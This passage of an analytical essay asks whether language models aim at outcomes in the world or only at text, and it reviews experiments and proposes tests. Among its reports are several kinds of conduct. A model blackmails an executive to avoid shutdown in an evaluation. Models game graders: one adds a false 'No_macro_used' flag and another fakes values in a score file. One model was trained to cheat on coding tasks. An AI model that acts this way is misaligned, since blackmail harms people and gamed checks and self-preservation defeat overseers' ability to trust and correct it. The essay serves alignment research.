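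These edits often change the answer in a sensible way. When a prompt asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" ranks highly in Claude Sonnet 4.5, although it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping it for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the correct answer for the new word 70 percent of the time. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda replicated some of the findings on an open model, as reported in a set of invited commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026).

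The method also confirmed the rhyme results. After "The soldier marched into the night," the model planned to end its next line with "fight". When the researchers replaced the planned word with "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead of "coming fight".

In another experiment, the model read a history of choices between A and B that ended in A, and then read that the last outcome had made it happy or sad. The lens showed words such as "repeat" after a happy outcome and "switch" after a sad one, and swapping these concepts reversed the model's next choice. But the prompt stated how the last choice had turned out and suggested repeating or switching, so the model could follow that advice without predicting what its next choice would lead to.

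Post-training also changes which concepts appear while the model reads. When a user mentions taking 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, the lens shows "unsafe" and "dangerous" in the post-trained model before the message ends. Before post-training, it shows "pain", "now" and "feels" at the same point. So the post-trained model represents a risk to the person as well as the wording of the message. Planning over outcomes in the world would require a representation like this, but the experiment didn't test whether the model chose its reply to reduce the risk.

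### "Leverage" in a blackmail test

In one alignment evaluation, Sonnet 4.5 plays an assistant with access to a company's email. In the emails it discovers one executive's affair, and it also learns that this person intends to switch the assistant off that day. While the model reads about the affair, the lens shows "leverage", "scandal" and the first part of "blackmail". When it reads about the shutdown, the lens shows "threat", "survival" and "preservation". Just before the model replies, "leverage" and "threatening" appear alongside "solution".

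These words describe a problem and a way to solve it, so they are much closer to a world target than "rabbit" is. But they also describe the story. Anyone who read these emails in a thriller would think of leverage, and a model would need the same concept to predict the next chapter. The lens can't distinguish a world target from a prediction about the story, because it describes every hidden state by the words that state tends to produce.

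The lens also showed "fake" and "fictional", and the researchers checked whether the model's recognition of the test affected its behaviour. They removed the vectors for such words, including "scenario", "benchmark" and "simulation", and ran six versions of the evaluation 30 times each. The share of runs with written reasoning that described the situation as a test fell from 71 to 3 percent. Blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 of 180 runs, or 7 percent.

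Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, calls this concerning and suggests that the model's good behaviour may have depended partly on knowing that it was being evaluated. But in most of the altered runs the model still refused, often reasoning that blackmail is wrong. In some of the others, it treated the shutdown in its written reasoning as a real threat and blackmail as the only way to prevent it.

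The edit caused the change in behaviour, and the written reasoning connects an action to an outcome. If that reasoning determined the action, the model had a world target in those 13 runs. But a text target would also explain them. Removing "fictional" and "benchmark" may lead the model to continue the text as a drama in which an assistant fights for survival, rather than as a test that an assistant passes. The experiment didn't change the model's representation of "leverage" or whether blackmail would prevent the shutdown, so it can't show that the model chose blackmail because of its predicted effect.

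The researchers also applied the lens to a model that earlier work had deliberately trained to cheat on programming tasks. At the start of its answers to ordinary coding requests, the lens showed "fake", "secretly" and "trick", which hardly appeared in a comparison model. This signal was already substantial after training on documents that described ways to cheat, before any reinforcement learning, and reinforcement learning on coding tasks then strengthened it. So words that seem to reveal an intention can come from training on text alone, and finding them doesn't show that the model learned to choose actions for their results.

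### Editing what the model takes to be rewarded

An experiment on rewards comes closer to what the Sokoban study did. During tests of another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found reasoning about grading that did not appear in what the model wrote. The model was told not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut, but it used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its program. The autoencoder's descriptions of the model's hidden states mentioned a grader and presented the line as an attempt to mislead that grader.

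These descriptions can contain invented details, so the researchers looked for causal evidence in a simpler setting with Claude Opus 4.6. A user asked for a random odd number between 0 and 100, but the system prompt contained a formula that gave a reward of 0.2 for even numbers. Without the formula, the model always answered with an odd number. With it, the model almost always gave an even one, such as 42, and never mentioned the reward.

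According to the autoencoder's descriptions, even numbers would earn a reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions. They then used the edit to steer the model, as in their rhyme experiment, but at the last character of the formula. The model gave odd numbers more often than it did when steered with a random vector, and every answer was still a number.

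This experiment improves on the rhyme experiment, where the added vector might just have promoted the word "mouse". Here the word "reward" was edited, and the measure was whether the answer was odd or even. Making the word "penalty" more likely would not explain why the model gave more odd numbers, so the edit probably changed something the model uses to choose its answer.

The result is fragile, because the share of even answers depended heavily on the size of the reward in the formula and on small details of the prompt and the computation. The researchers also could not reproduce the behaviour in the publicly available version of the model.

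The experiment also does not show whether the model predicted an effect of its answer. The reward existed only as text in the prompt, so no answer earned anything. A formula that rewards even numbers can work as an instruction to write one, and changing "reward" to "penalty" can turn it into an instruction to avoid them. A model that only weighed this hint against the user's request would respond to the edit in the same way as a model that predicted the effect of its answer.

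The reward experiment is the closest evidence so far of a world target in a language model. It changed how the model represents the consequences of an answer, and the answer changed accordingly, whereas the rhyme experiments changed a word the model was going to write. Bush and colleagues' edits to the Sokoban network are more convincing because they worked reliably and the boxes moved within the game. The reward experiment would be comparable if the model's answer had produced a result that the researchers could change separately from the prompt.

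### When writing is acting

Someone might object that the distinction between text and world no longer holds once a model can use tools. If a model can open a motorised window by writing a command, then writing the command is an action, and a model that aims to write it would also seem to be aiming at an open window.

The objection is correct that such text has real effects, and these matter for safety whatever the model's target is. A blackmail email does the same harm whether the model sent it to avoid being shut down or because it seemed to fit a story. When a model uses tools, developers can also train it on those effects, so predicting them can help it earn a higher score.

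But, as with a robot arm that carries out Blocksworld moves, a real effect doesn't show that the model chose the action to produce it. The model may write the command to open the window because such commands usually follow complaints about the heat, or because the command will open the window.

A model can call a tool without relying on its result, as a case from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shows. A user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model ran the tool and then reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. A trace of its computation showed that it had worked out an answer before calling the tool and attended more strongly to that answer than to the tool's output. The call therefore seems to have had little effect on the answer.

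A stronger version of the objection is that results come back to the model as text. If a sensor reports "window: open", the model could be aiming to get that report rather than to open the window. With a working sensor, both goals lead to the same behaviour, and training that scores the model by the sensor's report rewards them equally. The goals lead to different behaviour when the model can produce the report without opening the window.

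The workspace researchers describe a similar case from an audit of Opus 4.6. The model was asked to improve a system's performance score, but it edited the file that contained the score instead. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values and "realistic" in the sentence where it decided to make the edit. If the model edited the file in order to produce a high score there, its target was in the world, since the file exists outside the model's own text, though it was not the target the user wanted. But the model could have made the same edit by continuing a familiar pattern in which a struggling programmer fakes the numbers.

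## Experiments that could tell a text target from a world target

Almost anything a language model writes could, like the edited score file, come from either a text target or a world target. An experiment can tell the two apart only if a model with a text target would write different words from a model with a world target.

### The imitation problem

A policy whose actions are words assigns a probability $\pi(w \mid x)$ to each continuation $w$ of a text $x$, just as a text predictor does. Every policy for writing is therefore also a distribution over texts.

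Conversely, we can describe any predictor as pursuing a goal. If the predictor has distribution $\pi$, we can define the utility of a continuation as $u(w) = \ln \pi(w \mid x)$. A system that picks each continuation with probability proportional to $e^{u(w)}$ then reproduces $\pi$ exactly. But a goal defined this way only restates what the predictor writes.

The authors of the training text had real goals. Let $\pi_g(w \mid x)$ be the probability that an author with goal $g$ writes $w$, and $P(g \mid x)$ the probability that the author of text $x$ has that goal. The best prediction is then

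$$P(w \mid x) = \sum_g P(g \mid x)\,\pi_g(w \mid x)$$

Suppose 80 percent of speakers in hot rooms want the window open, and 90 percent of those ask for it, compared with 10 percent of the others. A good predictor writes the request with probability $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$. If the speaker has already complained twice and tried the latch, the probability that they want the window open might rise to 0.99. The predictor would then write the request 89 percent of the time, because the text now describes a persistent person.

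Running a model repeatedly in one fixed setting shows only how often it produces each continuation. Suppose it asks for the window to be opened in 74 of 100 runs. That result fits both a system that predicts what such speakers would say and a system that wants fresh air. A thousand more runs would estimate the rate more precisely, but wouldn't distinguish between the two.

Alignment researchers often express this by calling a pre-trained model a simulator, which can produce the behaviour of characters with goals without sharing those goals. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) take a similar view in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, comparing a language model to a system that predicts what a camera will show. The "camera" is the whole process that turns events in the world into training text. They write that a pure predictor would never take drastic action to make its predictions easier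 unless it was predicting an agent that would do so, which is the imitation problem.

They also propose asking what "camera" any such model tracks, and how it computes its output from what it predicts the camera will show. A predictor outputs the most likely next observation, which corresponds to a text target. A paperclip maximizer would track the number of paperclips and choose the output that made the number highest, which corresponds to a world target. Both systems need a detailed model of the world.

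*Conditioning Predictive Models* lists possible signs of agency, such as seeking resources or resisting shutdown, but warns that a predictor will also show them when its prompt leads it to predict an agent. It suggests comparing the model with people. A model that behaved much more like an agent than people do would probably not be predicting an ordinary person, though it might be predicting an unusually determined one.

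A later essay, *Why Simulator AIs Want to Be Active Inference AIs*, compares the simulator view with predictive processing, a theory that describes the brain as a generative model. Creatures with brains plainly pursue outcomes, so even if "predictor" describes a language model well, that doesn't settle whether the model has a world target.

### Changing what an action does

Researchers can test beyond a single setting by changing the consequences of an action and checking whether the behaviour changes. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently.

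In their example, a mouse stands on the middle of three icy squares. It moves in the direction it chooses 75 percent of the time and slips the other way the rest of the time. The cheese is on the right 90 percent of the time and otherwise on the left. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$, and choosing left with probability 0.30. If the mouse instead slipped 75 percent of the time, these probabilities would swap, and a mouse that knew this and wanted the cheese would choose left.

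Psychologists use a similar rule for animals. According to *Navigation through the complex world* (2023), they classify behaviour as goal-directed if it changes when the link between action and outcome changes, or when the outcome becomes more or less valuable to the animal.

The mouse has to know about the change. A thermostat keeps sending the same signal after someone replaces the heater with a cooler, so Kenton and colleagues don't count it as an agent, even though its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the replacement. They also don't count most networks trained by reinforcement learning as agents, because only retraining would change their policy. A language model's weights are usually fixed too, but its prompt can describe a change.

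Telling the model about a change in the world brings back the imitation problem, because it also changes the text the model reads, and a model with only a text target can respond to that. The best tests therefore use cases where the words people would usually write differ from the words that would achieve the outcome.

Suppose a model runs a room by typing commands. A manual in its prompt describes what each command does, and a camera that the model can't control records whether the window is open. Normally, typing "open" opens the window.

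### Keep the words and change their effect

An experimenter could then change the manual and the equipment so that "open" locks the window and "vent" opens it. A model trying to open the window should type "vent", while a model that writes what people usually type in hot rooms should type "open".

However, a good predictor might also type "vent", because a person who had read the manual would. Typing "open" would count against a world target only if the model had understood the manual and had not treated the new entry as a misprint. Hubinger and colleagues suggest a similar test, which gives a model an extract from a physics textbook with the number of dimensions changed to seven. The model might work out the physics for seven dimensions, or it might continue the textbook it remembers.

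Changing the meanings of symbols in a programming language can test whether models follow the new meanings. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) swaps the meanings of familiar operators, or assigns their old meanings to symbols from the rarely used Caucasian-Albanian script. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) reports that, on programs written by people, such changes lowered median accuracy by 19 percentage points with the swapped meanings and by 32 points with the unfamiliar symbols. The unfamiliar symbols caused the larger drop even though they had no old meaning to interfere with the new one. A model's failure to adapt may therefore come from difficulty applying the new rules rather than from reliance on the symbols' usual meanings.

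Other results look more like a bias towards familiar text. *Program Semantic Inequivalence Game with Large Language Models* (2025) uses a test in which a line of Python swaps two built-in functions, such as `print` and `len`, and the model has to pick the correct one of two snippets. Without written reasoning, the two base models tested scored below GPT-3.5's 3.35 percent. Guessing would score 50 percent, so they almost always chose the code that normally works. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that small models could not learn from examples to swap labels such as "positive" and "negative".

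None of these answers had consequences, so the tests measure skill. Researchers would first need such a test to establish that a model can use the changed manual at all.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* proposes a test that varies whether a model's prediction can affect what happens. Researchers tell the model that they will try to do whatever it predicts, then ask which experiment they will run next and what the result will be. They then repeat the question but say they will ignore the answer. A model that names simpler experiments only when people will follow its prediction might be choosing its answers to make the future easier to predict. But people also suggest more manageable projects when they expect others to carry them out, so a model that only predicts what people would write could produce the same difference.

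### Keep the task and change what success brings about

A related test changes only the reward for doing well. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries or funding different policies. The choices were consistent enough that a ranking fitted to some of them predicted 94 percent of the rest.

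The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. According to the prompt, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. In each pair of prompts, one outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking and the other from the bottom third. Three judge models compared the two pieces without seeing the promised outcomes.

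A model that wrote in order to bring about its preferred outcomes should have written better pieces for those outcomes. Excluding ties, the pieces written for preferred outcomes won 51.2 percent of comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models were able to write better, since when the prompt stressed the importance of doing well, their pieces won 76.8 percent of comparisons with pieces written without that instruction. Telling a model that it was "world-class" instead of "skilled" also helped.

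These results fit a text target well, because a prompt that demands excellence should lead to better writing and the sponsor's choice of country should make no difference. They count against the idea that the choices in the first stage revealed aims that drive other behaviour. However, the models may not have believed the sponsor existed, and a model that always does its best cannot try harder for a cause it favours.

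Harmful outcomes did affect the writing. Pieces written to win money for a harmful cause won only 40.5 percent of comparisons with pieces written for no stated cause, even after Zhou and Ackerman removed refusals. The models may have held back to prevent harm. But post-training had probably taught them to avoid the causes the researchers chose, so the mention of such a cause might alone have made the writing worse.

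### Keep the effect and change the words

Researchers can also rename the commands without changing their effects, so that "open" becomes "q7". A model that picks commands for their effects should look up "q7" and type it, while one that relies on familiar sequences of commands should keep typing "open" or choose other wrong commands.

In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran this test in 16 environments, including an online shop and a simulated house. They replaced the names of actions with synonyms or meaningless symbols, but kept the description of what each action did. They were especially interested in models fine-tuned on recordings of successful runs.

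In the shop, one such model, AgentLM-14B, scored 61.2 with the original names, 4.44 with synonyms and 3.08 with meaningless symbols. GPT-3.5, without this fine-tuning, scored 46 with the original names and slightly more with the new ones. The fine-tuned model's high score therefore depended on the particular words, since the new names did not make the task harder in general. Other models without this fine-tuning mostly had stable scores, though GPT-5-mini fell from 36.2 to 1.25 in the shop with the symbols.

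*Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) describes similar errors after tools were renamed. A model trained on recorded examples tended to keep using the old names, while a model trained by reinforcement learning sometimes used the new ones. We would expect this if training on results makes a model attend more to what its actions do, but the evidence consists of selected examples.

Failing this test is more informative than passing it. If a model understands the new words but still fails, it was probably following a pattern of words. Passing shows that the model used a description of an effect to choose a command, but a model that only predicts what careful operators write would have to do that too.

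In *Show-Harness* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro controlled a robot that had to put objects on a plate. The model did nearly as well with arbitrary symbols for the robot's movements as with meaningful names, provided each symbol was explained in writing. Without the explanations, it had to try each symbol and watch what happened. It succeeded in only 1 of 20 attempts and worked out 23.3 percent of the symbols correctly. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) argues that a rule about effects can carry over from a calendar to a shop, but only if the model is shown the effect of each tool. Researchers should therefore check that the model knows what an arbitrary name such as "q7" does before they interpret a failure as evidence about its target.

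Paraphrasing the request is a simpler version of this test. A model should respond to "It would be nice to have some air" as it does to "open the window", whether its target is text or the world, so matching actions prove little. Large differences suggest that the model is responding to particular words. *Rephrase Before You Act* (2026) found that replacing "plate" with "dish" in the request lowered the success rates of two robot-control models by 19 and 56 points, even though the plate on the table was the same.

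### Edit the model's belief about a consequence

All the tests so far change the prompt. Researchers could instead leave the prompt as it is and edit the model's hidden states. The manual in the prompt would still say that "open" opens the window, but the edited states would represent "open" as locking it and "vent" as opening it.

A model with a world target should switch to "vent", while a model that has only learned that "open" follows complaints about heat should still type "open", because the complaints haven't changed. The edit would not rule out a predictor that works out what an informed operator would do, since that predictor also relies on a representation of what the commands do.

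In the closest experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed Claude Opus 4.6's representation of a reward to a penalty, and the model gave more odd numbers. Their autoencoder's descriptions also mentioned a suspicion that the prompt was an alignment evaluation. The edit might therefore have affected how the model expected a test of obedience to continue, as well as what it expected to receive for an even number.

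Another difficulty is that a representation of an outcome may also be a tendency to talk about it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* found that changing what a model tends to say can also change what it does. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. The model then behaved better in conversations without interruptions, and removing the new representations largely reversed the improvement. So a representation can be ready for use in speech and also guide action. In the window experiment, adding the idea "vent opens the window" might make the model type "vent" only because it has become more likely to say the word.

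Researchers could control for this by making the same edit when "vent" is useless, for example when the prompt asks for a closed window. If the edit only promotes the word, the model should still type "vent". If the edit changes what the model expects the command to do, "vent" should become less likely.

Researchers could also change the model's internal representation of the window from "shut" to "open". A model with a world target should then stop asking for the window to be opened. But a model with a text target should also ask less often, because conversations in rooms with open windows contain fewer such requests. As with the Othello network, this effect would show that the model has a working world model, but not that it has a world target.

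### Let the world depart from the plan

Suppose the model types "open", the motor starts, and the window jams. As with the block that the robot arm dropped, a model with a world target should try again, perhaps with the manual crank or a message to the caretaker, whereas a model following the expected sequence should go on to the next step and thank everyone for their patience.

An ordinary error message is a poor test because "Command failed" often comes just before another attempt in the transcripts that models learn from, so a model could retry just by predicting text. A better test would use a failure that few authors have encountered, with a solution that doesn't resemble the original plan.

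*When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) describes an automated way to produce such failures for agents that work in a computer terminal. The method takes a successful run and identifies an assumption behind the agent's strategy, such as the availability of a resource. It then makes that assumption false while keeping the goal reachable. Nobody tells the agent, which has to discover the problem, revise its strategy and complete the original task. The difference between its scores on the original and altered tasks measures how well it adapts.

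This is close to what we need, because the goal stays the same while the words that achieve it change. But the instructions state the goal, so a model that predicts what competent engineers would write would also look for another solution. Low scores also have a simple explanation, which is that agents often fail to notice that something has changed. In *AdaExploreBench* (2026), agents gave identical assessments of their environment before and after a change in 36.3 percent of the eligible episodes. For GPT-6-Luna, the figure was 65.6 percent.

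Researchers could measure a skill on its own to tell whether a model fails because it lacks the skill or because it isn't pursuing the outcome. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares how well a model performs a step alone with how well it performs that step within a larger task. In one task that required making a plan and carrying it out, no model performed perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still scored very highly for goal-directedness because they carried out the plan as well within the larger task as they did separately. If a model can free a jammed window when asked to but doesn't when the jam interrupts its own plan, we have some evidence that an open window was not its target.

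### Achieve the outcome in advance

If someone opens the window before the model has typed anything, a model whose target was an open window no longer has a reason to act. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) bases a definition of intention on this idea. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if another action would become as good as the one it chose once that other action was guaranteed to cause the outcome too. Someone who burns down his garage for the insurance money intends to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if the money were coming anyway. He does not intend to destroy the neighbour's car inside it, because guaranteeing the car's destruction would give him no reason to leave the garage alone.

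Their behavioural test fixes an outcome and checks whether the policy changes. If $\Gamma(M)$ is the policy that a system adopts in situation $M$, and $M_Y$ is the same situation with outcome $Y$ guaranteed, the test looks for

$$\Gamma(M_Y) \neq \Gamma(M)$$

The full definition adds conditions that exclude side effects. Ward and colleagues proved that this test matches their definition of intention if the system behaves optimally under every such change and switches policies only when it gains from switching.

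Ward and colleagues applied the test to GPT-4. When they told it to make a user say "banana", it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user had already said "banana", but kept hinting when the user said "apple" instead. In another conversation, a user who might be having a heart attack asked about taking aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for help. Once the user added that an ambulance was on the way, it recommended the aspirin.

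The "apple" version is a good control because it shows that mentioning a fruit was not enough to stop the hints. But in ordinary text, too, people stop asking for something once they have it, and they don't tell a patient to call an ambulance that is already coming, so a predictor would also stop. The experiments also show only individual conversations, not how reliably GPT-4 behaves this way.

Ward and colleagues give an example of how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 translated the instructions to teach the user. A more likely explanation is that naming the explosive alerted the model to the danger or made it give more weight to avoiding harm.

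In a video game, researchers can guarantee the outcome without adding a sentence. CoinRun rewards a network for reaching a coin. One network, trained with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level, still ran to the end when researchers put the coin directly in front of it. Another, trained with coins in many places, took the coin and no longer headed for the end. Ward and colleagues conclude that only the second network intended to get the coin.

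Animals can act for an outcome or out of habit. *Predictive representations* (2024) describes experiments in which rats learned to press a lever for food, which researchers then made less valuable. Rats that had trained moderately pressed less, while those that had trained extensively kept pressing. A language model could likewise begin by choosing words for their effects and continue out of habit, so a single test at the end of training might miss an earlier world target.

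The best version of the window experiment would use a sensor reading of the same form in every run and change only the value. Control runs would open the door instead. A model with a world target should stop when the window opens, continue when the door opens, and start again if the window blows shut. If it continues after the window opens, it may still have been aiming to get the window open for some additional purpose, such as showing that it can follow instructions.

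Researchers could run a similar test using people's reactions. Suppose one listener opens a window only when asked directly and another only after a hint. A model aiming to get the window open should learn which approach works for each person and stop once either has opened it. The "banana" game is a simple version of this test, since the outcome was something the user would say. But writers also adapt to their readers, and a model could be imitating them. Researchers would therefore need listeners who react differently from people in ordinary text, and would have to record what those listeners do.

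### A worked illustration

Several of these tests ask whether a model will choose unlikely words because they work. The following invented figures show how researchers could measure that. Suppose a separate text model, which serves as a reference, gives "open" a probability of 0.9 and "vent" a probability of 0.05. Only "vent" opens the window. In terms of expected text, choosing "vent" costs

$$\ln 0.9 - \ln 0.05 = \ln 18 \approx 2.89 \text{ nats}$$

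A nat is a unit of information like the bit, but based on natural logarithms. Let $p(y)$ be the reference probability of command $y$ and $u(y)$ the value of what the command achieves. A system that balances the two might choose according to

$$\pi(y) \propto p(y)\,e^{u(y)/b}$$

This rule gives the best trade-off between a high average value and staying close to the reference, where $b$ sets the price of moving away from it. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from an earlier model has this rule as its ideal solution. With $b = 1$ and a value for "vent" that is 4 higher than for "open", the odds between them are

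$$\frac{\pi(\text{vent})}{\pi(\text{open})} = \frac{0.05}{0.9}\,e^{4} \approx 3.03$$

so "vent" wins about 75 percent of the time between the two. With no difference in value, it would win about 5 percent of the time. An advantage of 2 would raise this to 29 percent, and the commands would be equally likely at an advantage of 2.89, where the value exactly pays for the unlikely word.

Researchers could vary how much an open window matters, for example by changing the temperature, and test whether the share of "vent" rises along this curve. If the model's choice of word did not depend on the word's effects, the share would stay near 5 percent. A single result could not test the curve, because some value of $u$ fits any share between 0 and 100 percent.

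### Why the reference must be a separate model

If we used the tested model's own probabilities as the reference, we could never find a departure from expected text, because the model's policy is also a distribution over text. A model that types "vent" 75 percent of the time gives it a probability of 0.75, so "vent" would count as the expected command.

An earlier version of the same model is a natural reference, but only if it has not already learned from the results of its commands. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) describes a simulated agent whose policy is pulled towards a learned default. If an action earns rewards for a long time, the default comes to favour it, and the agent is slow to change when the rewards stop. Similarly, a reference model that had spent months typing "vent" to open windows would treat "vent" as ordinary text, and the experiment would miss the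 effect of training on results.

The reference also has to be capable enough. A weak model might give "vent" a probability of only 0.05 because it misunderstood the manual. A model that better predicts what people who read manuals type might give it 0.75, without valuing open windows. Before relying on the figure of 2.89 nats, researchers should check that the reference can explain what "vent" does and predict what a skilled operator would type.

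Even with a good reference, there is an alternative explanation, because the formula in the illustration is also a form of Bayes' rule. Suppose "open" and "vent" start with probabilities 0.9 and 0.05, and the prompt implies that the transcript comes from a successful session. If "vent" succeeds 99 percent of the time and "open" 1.8 percent, the evidence of success favours "vent" by a factor of 55, which is almost exactly $e^4$. A predictor would then choose "vent" about 75 percent of the time because successful operators type it that often. Hubinger and colleagues treat fine-tuning with this kind of penalty as one possible way to condition a predictor, but they are uncertain whether models trained this way remain predictors.

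Another suggested experiment is to offer a model something it might value if it writes a string of nonsense. This test relies on the string being very improbable. But if the prompt contains the string and says what it does, the string is no longer improbable, because a character in a story who found such a password would probably type it.

Researchers could make imitation harder by describing an author who lacks information given to the model. Suppose the prompt includes the new manual, in which "vent" is the command that opens the window, but says that the next command comes from an operator who has never seen it. A good predictor should type "open", as that operator would. A model that selects commands to get the window open has a reason to type "vent". Information from the manual might also leak into the model's prediction of what the operator types, so researchers should compare cases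 in which the unexpected command has no useful effect. Leakage should occur in both cases, while a world target should affect the output only when the command has a useful effect.

### Evidence that would be persuasive

A persuasive experiment would first find a representation of the outcome. Researchers could look for it in conversations that contain none of the commands, and separately find how the model represents each command's effect. Before running the decisive test, they would settle on both representations and write down what every edit should do. Otherwise, they could search through thousands of directions until one happened to change the model's choice.

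Next, researchers would change the model's representation of the outcome from an open window to a shut one, without changing the prompt. The model should switch from the command that opens the window to the one that shuts it. To test whether predicted effects cause the switch, researchers would repeat the edit while holding the model's representations of the commands' effects at values that make the commands look equivalent. The edit should then no longer change which command the model chooses. If it still does, it is probably promoting the command's name directly, a weakness shared by many edits to planned rhymes.

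The same edit should also work without adjustment when the commands are renamed and when the model can no longer type commands. The model might then have to ask a caretaker to open the window or explain to a child how the latch works. These actions share almost no wording, so if the edit made the model choose whichever one would open the window, a preference for certain words would be hard to defend as the explanation. The model should also stop trying once the window is open and start again if it closes.

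Finally, researchers would change the speaker in the prompt to a shy guest or an operator who hasn't read the manual. If the effect disappears, the aim probably belongs to a character that the model was writing. If the model still gets the window open when its new character wouldn't, imitation of that character can't explain the result. A hidden character with its own aim could still be responsible, but it would be choosing the model's words for their effect on the window.
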